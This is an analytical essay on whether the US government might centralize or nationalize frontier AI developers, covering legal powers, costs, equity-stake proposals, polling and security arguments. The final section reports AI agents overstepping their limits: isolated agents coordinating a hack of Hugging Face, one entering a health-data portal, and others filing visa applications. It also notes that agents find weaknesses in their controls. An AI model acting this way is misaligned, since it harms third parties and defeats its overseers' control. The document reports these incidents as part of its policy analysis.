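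Threatening to exclude a developer from defense business may be more useful to the government than actually excluding it. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, any developer that trains limits into a model risks losing defense business if officials object to those limits. To avoid that, a developer that relies on government customers might sign a contract giving officials command of a training run. The pressure doesn't always work, since Anthropic refused. Anthropic's victory in California also shows that officials weaken their case when they attack a company's opinions.

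Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Having a copy of the model therefore didn't give the Pentagon the control it wanted, because the limits it objected to were in the weights. An agency that wants a model without such limits has to influence its training or learn to retrain it.

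### A president orders three companies to pool their work

Suppose that the DPA is still in force in early 2027 and the president orders OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to combine their computing power and research staff in one project under the Defense Department. If the order worked, it would be level B. The legal basis would differ greatly from one part of the order to another.

The companies would need antitrust protection for their first meetings. Title VII could provide it, but only through an agreement that the companies join voluntarily. If Google declined, the president would have to compel it to contribute its share. The department would also have to lift or work around its exclusion of Anthropic.

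Computing power is the easiest part to compel. Officials could place rated orders for data-center time or allocate it under Title I of the DPA, and would have to pay for it. Google owns most of the data centers it uses, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity, so some orders would go to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Any company that received an order could sue, arguing that the president hadn't made the necessary findings or that the order exceeded the statute. Customers who lost capacity would find it harder to win damages from the company, because the DPA protects companies that break other contracts to obey an order.

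The government has a weaker legal case for taking command of the training run. It would argue that it was buying a service on terms it had written, while the companies would argue that no one has ever sold that service. If the government demanded weights and secret methods, the same dispute would arise, and the companies would also claim compensation. A company could add a First Amendment claim if officials told it what values to train into the model, although after the D.C. Circuit's ruling officials would probably describe those values as a product specification.

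The order could not bind the staff, so researchers whom the companies assigned to the project could quit. Officials could offer high pay and quick security clearances, but foreign researchers might be unable to get clearances at all.

The first lawsuit could be filed within hours. A federal judge can freeze an order for up to 14 days, and can usually extend the freeze once, while preparing to hear the case. Truman signed his steel order on April 8, 1952. A district judge ruled against him about three weeks later, and the Supreme Court issued the final ruling on June 2, 55 days after the order. In the Anthropic dispute, the California ruling came 177 days after Hegseth's finding, and the D.C. Circuit's came after 206. If the department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude started in early March, it expired before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

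A ruling on the pooling order would depend largely on whether the judges thought money could repair the harm. When Congress has clearly authorized a taking, courts usually let it proceed and leave the owners to sue for payment. In *Youngstown*, the companies got an injunction partly because it was doubtful that they could recover money for an unlawful seizure. Judges could therefore let the government take the data-center time but block it from commanding the runs.

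Even a quick court ruling might come too late to protect the model weights. The steel companies got their mills back intact after they won in court. If officials copied three developers' models on the first day, a judge could order them to delete the files, but the companies would have no easy way to check that every copy was gone. This gives a president who expects to lose in court a reason to take the weights first, although taking them wouldn't by itself centralize the developers.

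Congress would have to provide most of the money. Under the current stopgap, the Defense Department can't use the funds to start new programs or sign multiyear contracts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. If Congress passed another stopgap on the same terms, the project would have to rely on older funds or on the companies agreeing to wait for payment, which they would have little reason to do if they were suing the government.

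### What a new law could do

Congress could remove most of these obstacles by creating an AI agency, authorizing it to command frontier training, requiring companies to hand over models, and banning other large training runs. That would reach level C. The owners would still be entitled to compensation for what the government took, and the companies' employees could still leave.

Congress could also grant a president the power in advance. A 1916 army spending law allowed the president to take over transportation in wartime. Wilson relied on it when he took the railroads, and Congress set the owners' rent almost three months later. A similar clause in an annual defense bill would attract much less attention than a bill to nationalize AI, and would give a president a better chance in court than any new reading of the DPA.

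Passing such a law would take support from both parties. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so the incoming Democratic majority, with at least 56 seats, would need up to four Republicans and the president's signature. Funding alone could pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, which would probably rule out a power to compel AI training. Democrats have also promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts and investments from the past two years, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). They seem unlikely to give this administration open-ended power over AI companies without a war or a very damaging incident.

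## Weighing the firms' bargaining power against political will

A president with weak legal grounds for ordering developers into a national project can still offer them a deal. The companies' owners and key staff would accept only if they expected to do better inside the project than outside it. Officials would make the offer only if they expected to gain more from the deal than from buying models and regulating the developers. Each side can therefore gain by making refusal worse for the other.

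A government can lower the price of a developer's cooperation by making a threat, even if it never carries the threat out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's owners expect the company to be worth $1 trillion if it stays independent. If officials then hint that they will withhold permits and contracts, and the owners believe this would cost them $100 billion, the owners should accept any deal worth more than $900 billion to them.

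Centralization requires at least two leading developers, which makes the bargain harder. Each company would like its rivals to join while it stays out, because the rivals' researchers would be busy with government work and their customers would be looking for another supplier. But if the project got first claim on new chips, staying out could mean falling behind. A government might therefore sign one company on generous terms to pressure the others to join.

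### What the companies hold

A developer's staff are its strongest asset in a negotiation, because they can leave and few people can replace them. jhallard, the former laboratory engineer, suggests that a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Hiring such people one at a time doesn't necessarily reproduce what they did together. Meta recruited top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by jhallard's account it was still not back among the leading American laboratories in early 2026. Meta's trouble may have had other causes, but a government recruiting the same way would be offering lower salaries.

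Much of what these people know is not written down. According to jhallard, engineers choose some settings for a training run by guesswork, experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and a disappointing run may take intricate work to diagnose. Officials could copy a developer's code, data and model weights and still lack the people who know which parts matter.

Computing power also protects the companies. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would still have to deal with the cloud companies that rent data-center capacity to the developer. It would also take on the developer's commitments to buy computing power, which jhallard says run to billions or tens of billions of dollars. Google is in a stronger position because it relies less on rented capacity and designs its own AI chips.

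The companies' investors are another obstacle to a takeover. jhallard expects that coercing any one developer would lead investors to lower their valuations of all of them and to doubt hundreds of billions of dollars in planned construction. A president who watches the stock market has good reason to avoid that, unless the market has already crashed.

Political donations don't always buy influence. According to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*, Elon Musk gave $158 million to a group supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, and Paxton lost. But this was one race in a year when voters turned against the president's party. Lobbying may work better on the wording of a bill, which few voters read.

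### What the government holds

jhallard lists six levers that a determined government could use on the industry and finds a weakness in each.

| Lever | How the government could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | Give favored developers chips and electricity first, or seize data centers | New chip orders take months or years, though a data center could change hands in weeks |
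| Digital capital | Move weights, data and training methods from one laboratory to another | Undocumented know-how stays behind |
| Money | Offer subsidies, loan guarantees, prepaid contracts and protection from lawsuits | Cash alone doesn't produce a frontier model, and the attached audits slow the work |
| Governance | Use investigations or a bailout to get board seats and replace executives | Researchers may leave or stop trying hard |
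| Talent | Favor cooperative companies when granting visas and security clearances | May drive away foreign researchers |
| Regulation | Write permits, tariffs and environmental rules that suit cooperative companies | Slows the others without making the favored company more capable |

The White House can also influence who runs a company without owning a stake in it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes the White House as instrumental in restoring Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after a series of scandals. The government had no stake in Nvidia. An administration that can help decide who leads the main supplier of AI chips has considerable informal power over the developers who need them.

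The government's main disadvantage is that it knows less than the companies do. Officials can check test scores, audit records and a company's eagerness to cooperate, but jhallard thinks they will struggle to judge how quickly a laboratory is improving or which one will be near the frontier in six months. They might sign the most agreeable companies instead of the best ones, and a project that combined two companies behind the frontier would not count as centralization.

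### Whether a seized laboratory would keep working

To show how coercion could fail, jhallard imagines the Pentagon gradually tightening its hold on Anthropic. After a legal fight, the company delivers the model officials want, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and their replacements have to learn how fragile systems work. Investors worry that the government could requisition the company's secrets, so the company has trouble raising money for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government steps in with loan guarantees, demands board seats, reports and classified work in return, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

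Even a partial slowdown could erase the lead that the government wanted to protect. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026. If a takeover halved a laboratory's pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, the laboratory would lose that lead in 14 months, because it would make only seven months of progress in that time.

This scenario is less convincing for a project that includes most of the leading developers. An engineer who quits Anthropic today can join OpenAI or Google, but not if all three belong to the same project. Some people would retire, move abroad or start companies, though a ban on private frontier training would make starting a company less attractive. The project would then keep more of its staff, but it still could not force them to work extra hours.

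The scenario also assumes that the company resists, but it might have good reasons to join. Guaranteed computing power would free it from constant fundraising. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) notes that leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to the others, whereas a joint project would let them all slow down at once. Researchers who would refuse to loosen a model's limits for the Pentagon might volunteer for a project meant to slow development.

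The staff's leverage may also shrink, because every frontier laboratory is trying to automate its own research, as jhallard acknowledges. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks more like an ordinary defense contractor. Wiblin says there is growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If they do, most of a laboratory's ability would be in its model weights and computing power, and a government can seize both.

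jhallard thinks the likeliest course in the long run may be that the government waits until the companies no longer depend on people who can walk out. A forecast to 2035 should therefore treat staff departures as a strong deterrent for the next year or two and a weaker one after that, if automation goes as the companies hope.

### What the developers would cost

A government could overcome the owners' objections by paying them enough. OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Taking $1 trillion for each as a round figure, buying both would cost

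2 × $1 trillion = $2 trillion.

Buying the two companies would take more than a quarter of the federal government's annual spending, which is a little over $7 trillion, or about 40 percent if each company cost $1.5 trillion. Most federal spending already goes to benefits such as Social Security and Medicare, to defense and to interest. YouGov's *Policy Support* (2026), a survey, put the part that Congress sets each year for non-military purposes at about $733 billion in 2026. At the lower price, the two companies would cost 2.7 times that amount.

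Unlike ordinary spending, a buyout would give the government companies that it could later sell. The government could also borrow the money. At 4 percent, interest on a $2 trillion debt would cost $80 billion a year, slightly more than the $73 billion cut in non-military spending that YouGov asked Americans about. A country that feels threatened could afford this, but a buyout would be hard to get through Congress in an ordinary year.

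Google's and Meta's laboratories have no market price because investors can buy shares only in the companies that own them. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google's search engine, its advertising business and YouTube, and Meta's laboratory is part of a social media company. The government would have to buy a corporation worth more than $1 trillion, made up mostly of businesses it doesn't want, or separate the laboratory from it. Separating it would mean dividing data centers, chips and code that the laboratory shares with other departments, and agreeing on how Google's products could keep using the models. xAI raises the same difficulty now that it is part of SpaceX, whose rockets the government depends on.

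If Congress authorized a seizure, the government would still owe the owners just compensation. In his bill, Senator Bernie Sanders tries to avoid this payment by calling the transfer of stock a tax. The companies would almost certainly challenge that in court.

The government could, however, centralize development without buying the companies, by paying them to work for it. jhallard put developers' valuations at about 25 times their yearly revenue in early 2026. At that ratio, a $1 trillion company takes in $40 billion a year, and replacing all the revenue of two such companies for a year would cost $80 billion. Their revenue has grown quickly since then. If it were twice as high, the payment would be $160 billion, close to the yearly cost of a project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo. The owners would ask for more than lost revenue, because customers who left during the project might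 never return. Even so, a year's work would cost far less than the companies themselves, so the high price of a buyout is a much weaker argument against centralization than against nationalization.

### The proposals of 2026

In early June 2026, politicians from opposite sides proposed that the government own part of the leading AI companies. On Monday, Sanders called in a newspaper essay for 50 percent stakes. On Thursday, NOTUS reported that senior officials had held early talks with AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, about the companies voluntarily giving up shares. By Friday, Trump was telling reporters that the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Reuters columnist Mike Dolan, who recounts these events, adds that Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on economics.

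The two plans differ greatly in size and method. Fortune (2026) reported that companies would donate shares under the plan that Trump and OpenAI favored, and that some industry sources expected stakes of 1 to 5 percent. The shares would start a Public Wealth Fund, which OpenAI had proposed in April. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, but Anthropic was not taking part.

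Trump was still pursuing the idea later that month, saying of the American people that "It would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026). Reports emerged in early July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, or a little under $400 per American household.

Sanders's bill would give the public far more, along with votes and board seats. Sovereign wealth funds usually invest surplus government revenue (Schena 2026). The US government runs a deficit, so this fund would have to get its assets from the companies.

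The administration's best precedent is Intel. In August 2025, Trump called for the chipmaker's chief executive to resign. Days later he announced that Intel would give the government about 10 percent of its shares in return for up to $8.9 billion from the Commerce Department. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion. Mint counts 43 deals in Trump's second term involving shares or rights to buy them, costing around $30 billion in total, and cites analysts who say the legal authority for many of the deals is untested.

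The Intel deal shows that a president can get the government a stake in a large company without a new law, by combining public criticism with an offer of money. A president has less to offer OpenAI, which has raised far more private money than Intel got from the government. CBS News lists chipmakers, a steel company and several minerals companies among the government's main holdings, but no frontier developer.

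Trump has recently sounded more cautious. He told CNBC on November 23 that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, such as possible insider trading charges against the government. Semafor has since reported that he was still considering a stake.

### Whether a small stake leads to control

Dolan suggests the government could expand a minority stake over time to gain more control, and notes that Trump said he "should have asked for more" from Intel. But the terms of a stake matter more than its size. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over large training runs, which is part of the control needed for level A.

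A small government stake could also make a takeover less likely. Kalash describes a stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent as possible "political insurance" for the companies, cheaper than heavy regulation, an antitrust case or a forced breakup. A government that profits from a company may be slower to investigate it. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) raises a related objection to the Sanders fund, that public ownership ties the public interest to a company's profits and share price.

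A government stake in a developer would also discourage officials from seizing the company. If a takeover halved the value of a $1 trillion developer, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $25 billion. That is a small part of the federal budget, but if the stake were held in a fund that paid dividends to households, millions of voters would notice the loss.

Kalash would reduce the conflict of interest by putting the shares in a separate fund with limited or no votes, and by keeping officials off the company's board unless they were independent trustees. But some supporters want more than a return on the shares. The Windfall Trust, a research group cited in Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*, notes that a fund might be expected both to earn the most money for citizens and to keep influence over frontier systems. The second goal gives officials a reason to use their votes.

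A passive stake in one developer should therefore barely change the estimated likelihood of centralization. The estimate should rise if one federal body holds voting shares in several developers. It should also rise if the government gets a stake by rescuing a company, because that company would depend on federal money and would have trouble refusing further terms.

### The case against state control and the case for it

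In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of public ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing, a narrower meaning than Cheng and Katzke give the word. He argues that competing companies find out what works by trying different things, whereas under public ownership officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He thinks broad taxes or general regulations could address the public's concerns.

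This argument applies especially to centralization, which would replace several research programs with one. Developers have benefited from pursuing different approaches. jhallard attributes OpenAI's strength in mathematics and science to its early investment in reasoning models. If the only American project had not made that investment, the country might have learned about the method from a foreign competitor. Officials who expect a decisive race within two years may care less about this, because the benefits of variety take time to appear and a single project could use all the chips on the best method known.

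Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, by contrast, argue that the government should turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors decide the companies can't earn enough. They see signs of financial trouble, because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, the best models perform much alike, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Under their proposal, public laboratories would do the research and local or regional utilities would run the data centers. Congress would oversee the laboratories, which could make their models more open and stop racing each other to build larger ones.

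If one federal authority took command of training at both companies soon after they failed, the plan would reach level B. It would also cost much less than $2 trillion. But the plan could lose many of the best researchers, a weakness the paper partly concedes. It would cut their pay to civil-service levels and let anyone who objects go elsewhere, and Google and Meta could probably keep their laboratories open with money from advertising. A crash caused by models becoming cheap and interchangeable would also weaken the national-security reason for owning the companies that make them.

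The government would need its own experts too, however it got control. Schneier and Sanders point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, but none of these competes with the leading American developers. Wiblin thinks Congress should properly fund the federal office that would probably handle US AI regulation. An administration that is still short of people to test models would have trouble deciding when to start and stop a training run, and would probably leave most of those decisions to the companies' managers.

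### What voters support

Most polls about AI ask whether the government should regulate it. A few have asked about ownership or control.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, as "a Senator" proposed | 69% support |
| Verasight, June 2026 | The same, naming Bernie Sanders | 64% support |
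| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in AI safety disputes | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Plymouth Union Public Research, August 2025 | Government stakes in national-security companies that receive taxpayer support | 62% in favor |
| People's Policy Project, September 2026 | Public ownership and operation of AI, Democratic voters only | More support than opposition |

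The stock-transfer result comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which covered 1,690 adults and randomly assigned half of them to each version of the question. The margin of error for half the sample is about 4 points, so the difference between 69 and 64 percent could be chance. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported the result as support for public ownership. But Verasight didn't tell respondents that the government might get votes or board seats, or ask whether officials should run the companies.

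The 69 percent is probably also too high as a measure of firm opinion. Verasight gave people no "not sure" option on the stock transfer, whereas 35 percent chose that option on safety disputes. If 35 percent had been unsure about the transfer too, and the others had divided as before, support would have been

0.65 × 69 = 45 percent.

Only 21 percent strongly supported the transfer. An organized campaign against it could change many of the other minds.

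On the other side, Opinion Today (2026) carries the headline of a July CNBC report, which describes voters as wary of government ownership in companies as the Trump administration takes equity stakes. People may like the idea of receiving AI profits but dislike the idea of this president owning businesses. The polling firm Plymouth Union Public Research found majority support for government stakes, but it asked about companies that receive public money (The Washington Times, 2025).

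The transfer has support in both parties. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans support it, though Republican support fell to 48 percent when the question named Sanders. Yet according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. Many Democrats probably want a public share of AI but distrust the current administration. Under a Democratic president, support for government control could therefore grow among Democrats and shrink among Republicans.

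A president also could not count on fear of China alone to win public support for a national project. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as very or extremely important for the government, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

### What the president and the new Congress could do

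The November 2026 elections left neither party with everything it would need for a national project. Democratic voters are friendlier to public ownership, but Democrats don't hold the presidency. Trump, who likes taking stakes in companies, will face a Congress that wants to investigate those stakes. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told CBS News that Democrats are "definitely going to be looking into the equity stakes in particular". The administration made these investments without asking Congress, and some Democrats had already requested documents about several of them.

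Trump told the New York Times after the elections, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us", according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). He added that he was open to good ideas. Democrats are far short of the votes to override a veto, so any law that centralizes developers before January 2029 would almost certainly need his agreement.

Wiblin describes ways for Congress to act despite the veto. It can attach measures to bills a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defense bill. The Senate can hold up nominees for AI-related jobs. Committees can make company employees testify under oath about which models they are training and how much computing power they use. Officials would then know more about what each company has, which would reduce the government's disadvantage in any later negotiation, though hearings would not give it control of anything.

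The current stalemate covers only part of the forecast period, since Trump's term ends in January 2029 and almost seven of the nine years to the end of 2035 come after that. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) argues that a Democrat could win the party's next presidential nomination by campaigning to nationalize popular targets, including AI. Its author, an advocate of public ownership, commissioned the poll that supports this advice, and presidents often deliver less than they promised as candidates. But a president who had campaigned on public ownership and had a friendly Congress could enact a law that neither party can pass now.

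A frightening incident could change opinion sooner. Wiblin expects that only an incident at least as shocking as the July 2026 hacks could change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him. He also expects the public to become so angry that politicians might treat interfering with AI companies as desirable in itself. He guesses that the better-informed campaigners would unite behind the slogan "ban superintelligence". A government that adopted that ban would stop the most advanced training instead of taking it over, so a shock could greatly increase political will but raise the chance of centralization by less.

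## Weighing the security reasons for and against centralization

Whether a shock leads to a government takeover or something milder depends on what officials fear. They might fear that foreign spies will steal the best models, that private companies will hold dangerous abilities, that AI agents will act outside their developers' control, or that the armed forces will need something no company will supply. The government can respond to each problem without centralizing the developers, though that won't always be enough.

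| Security worry | Lightest measure that could meet it | When only central control would |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and research secrets | Mandatory security standards, with help from intelligence agencies | Companies can't reach the necessary standard separately, even with help |
| Dangerous abilities in private hands | Government testing before release, and limits on who may use a model | Officials won't accept any company holding the model |
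| Loss of control over AI agents | Incident reports, outside inspectors and a legal power to halt training | Competing companies keep cutting corners and regulators can't stop them |
| Military need | Buying models, or a priority order | The military wants a model no company will train, or sole use of the best one |

### Theft of models and research secrets

Theft is the strongest of the four reasons for central control, because the companies' own statements support it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced government-backed hackers. The company added that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level of security either.

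The research organization RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale of 1 to 5. On December 4, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the claim. But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said the same on the record. Defenses at that level may stop criminals but are far too weak to stop China.

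Insiders are also a security risk. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. According to Asianet Newsable, the criminal complaint alleges that people used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government. No court has tested the allegations. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake American companies, but did not say that a foreign state was involved.

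The government responded with an ordinary prosecution. A guarded federal site would make it harder to plant a recorder, but it would not remove the risk from insiders. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, a guarded Manhattan Project site.

Hastings-Woodhouse's report on a centralized project cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. The government can provide such help without taking control of training. IFP, a think tank, wants the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to show developers how to audit their software, which can contain billions of lines of code. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA offer developers and data centers voluntary help in detecting threats. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* suggests that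 the government share intelligence with the companies.

Voluntary help may not be enough, because good security is expensive and slows research. Rosen says the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see. A company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors, but a law requiring it of every company would remove most of that disadvantage. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

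An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that light regulation can't protect AI laboratories because they resemble private nuclear facilities more than drug companies. The comparison is good, but it supports strict regulation better than it supports a government takeover. Private companies own most American nuclear power plants and run them under federal licenses, with armed guards and detailed security rules. RAND studied seven sets of security rules from US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care as possible models for AI, and warns that overly strict rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out.

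*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. A government could accept that responsibility and still let the companies decide what to train.

Central control would also do little to stop distillation, a common way of copying a model by training another model on its outputs. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were using this method (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation requires only access to the model, so even perfect protection of the weights would not stop it. A national project could prevent it by refusing to sell access, but would then lose the revenue that now pays for much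 of the research.

It is also uncertain whether the government would protect frontier AI well. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The same agencies would have to protect a national project. But the case for centralizing becomes much stronger if the most dangerous models need isolated buildings and staff with security clearances. A company could hardly run an ordinary business under those conditions, and the government might not have enough cleared experts to staff several such sites.

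### Whether one project would be safer than several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. It uses "centralization" to mean merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, which is more drastic than level B.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could use the government's best defenses and spend more on security than any one company. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner, before its defenses were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a large enough project could give attackers more ways to get in than the separate companies did combined.

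A simple example shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three companies has a 20 percent chance of losing its best model to thieves in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent.

A single project would be safer unless the stronger attacks raised its risk of theft above 49 percent. The real threshold is probably lower because the three companies' risks are not independent. A flaw in software they all use could expose them together. If federal help cut each company's risk to 5 percent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 14 percent, and merging the companies could reduce the risk by much less.

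Forethought concludes that a single project would be harder to steal from but would give thieves a stronger motive, and that it isn't clear which effect is larger. Its researchers are more confident that centralization would stop weaker thieves than that it would stop China, which has great resources and would try especially hard. They also think the government could secure several projects, but say they are not security experts.

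One reader objected that this analysis compares the two options at the same date. By that date, a merged project with all the companies' chips might have a more capable model than any separate company would, which is partly why it looks like a more valuable target. Most of the risks depend on what a model can do, so the reader would compare the options at the same level of capability.

Suppose the merged project reaches a given level of capability in 2028 and the separate companies reach it in 2029. Spies would want the companies' models in 2029 about as much as the project's in 2028. But three companies might have such a model in 2029, and a thief would need to get into only the worst-protected one. Although the merged project would have a year less to prepare its defenses, on this comparison it looks safer than Forethought's analysis suggests.

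The objection is sound but not decisive. Forethought doubts that a merged project would be faster, since bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could offset the benefit of more chips. Foreign governments might also attack a project because the US government runs it, however capable its models are.

Forethought's researchers tentatively judge centralization harmful on balance, mainly because it would give the people in charge so much power. With no competing laboratories, fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had secretly trained the project's AI to be loyal to one person. The president and the project would also be more closely tied, which would make a coup easier. Presidents seldom reject a plan because it gives them too much power, but this argument could persuade members of Congress whose votes a project would need.

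The danger would be smaller if, as Forethought suggests, the central project did only the basic training and safety testing, and private companies adapted its models and sold access to them. A project like this that included two leading developers would still be level B, but it would leave more of the industry in business and might meet less resistance.

### Dangerous abilities and the Fable 5 suspension

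On September 1, 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework (*Path to Astra*). At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that an emergency review group formed, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The NSA called such discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other agencies said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

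*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) concludes that a weapon of mass destruction can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. The government has so far tried to control who uses the models. In May 2026, the advocacy group ARI welcomed reports that the White House planned to screen frontier models before release, and called for more than voluntary oversight (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026). An executive order on June 2 created a screening process but made it voluntary.

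Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off every customer, so it decided to extend the suspension to Americans.

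The government feared that attackers could get around the safeguards on Fable, which had the same underlying abilities as Mythos. A company that the government called a trusted partner had found a way to do so, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies that company as Amazon. The administration accused Anthropic of recklessness, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The public evidence doesn't show who was right about how serious the danger was.

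In late June the government relaxed the order to let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls altogether on June 30, after 18 days, and customers began to regain access to Fable on July 1.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with officials on how it releases current and future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would let federal agencies test its frontier models before release, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

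The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The order gave officials influence over future releases, but they did not ask to direct Anthropic's training or to reserve the model for government use. The company's promises seem to have satisfied them. This is good evidence that a government worried about dangerous abilities will first restrict access and then negotiate.

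Restricting customers doesn't help if the danger lies in models that companies use only internally. Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. If officials decided that no private company should have such a model, level B wouldn't be enough, because taking over OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Google, Meta and xAI free to build one. They would need either level C, which adds a ban on other private frontier training, or a ban without a national project.

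### Agents that act outside their limits

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated a large hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recounts that another OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's public health system. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

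On October 16, three federal agencies, including the NSA, published ten practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The agencies advise developers to be able to shut agents down quickly and to expect that agents will often find weaknesses in the controls around them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this was the first government guidance of its kind, and it is voluntary. The Super Intelligence Force is considering whether to make incident reports mandatory.

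Clayton has also made it clear that the government would blame the developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said in an interview reported by MeriTalk. If the government directed the training, it would share responsibility for the next escape, which gives officials a reason to remain regulators.

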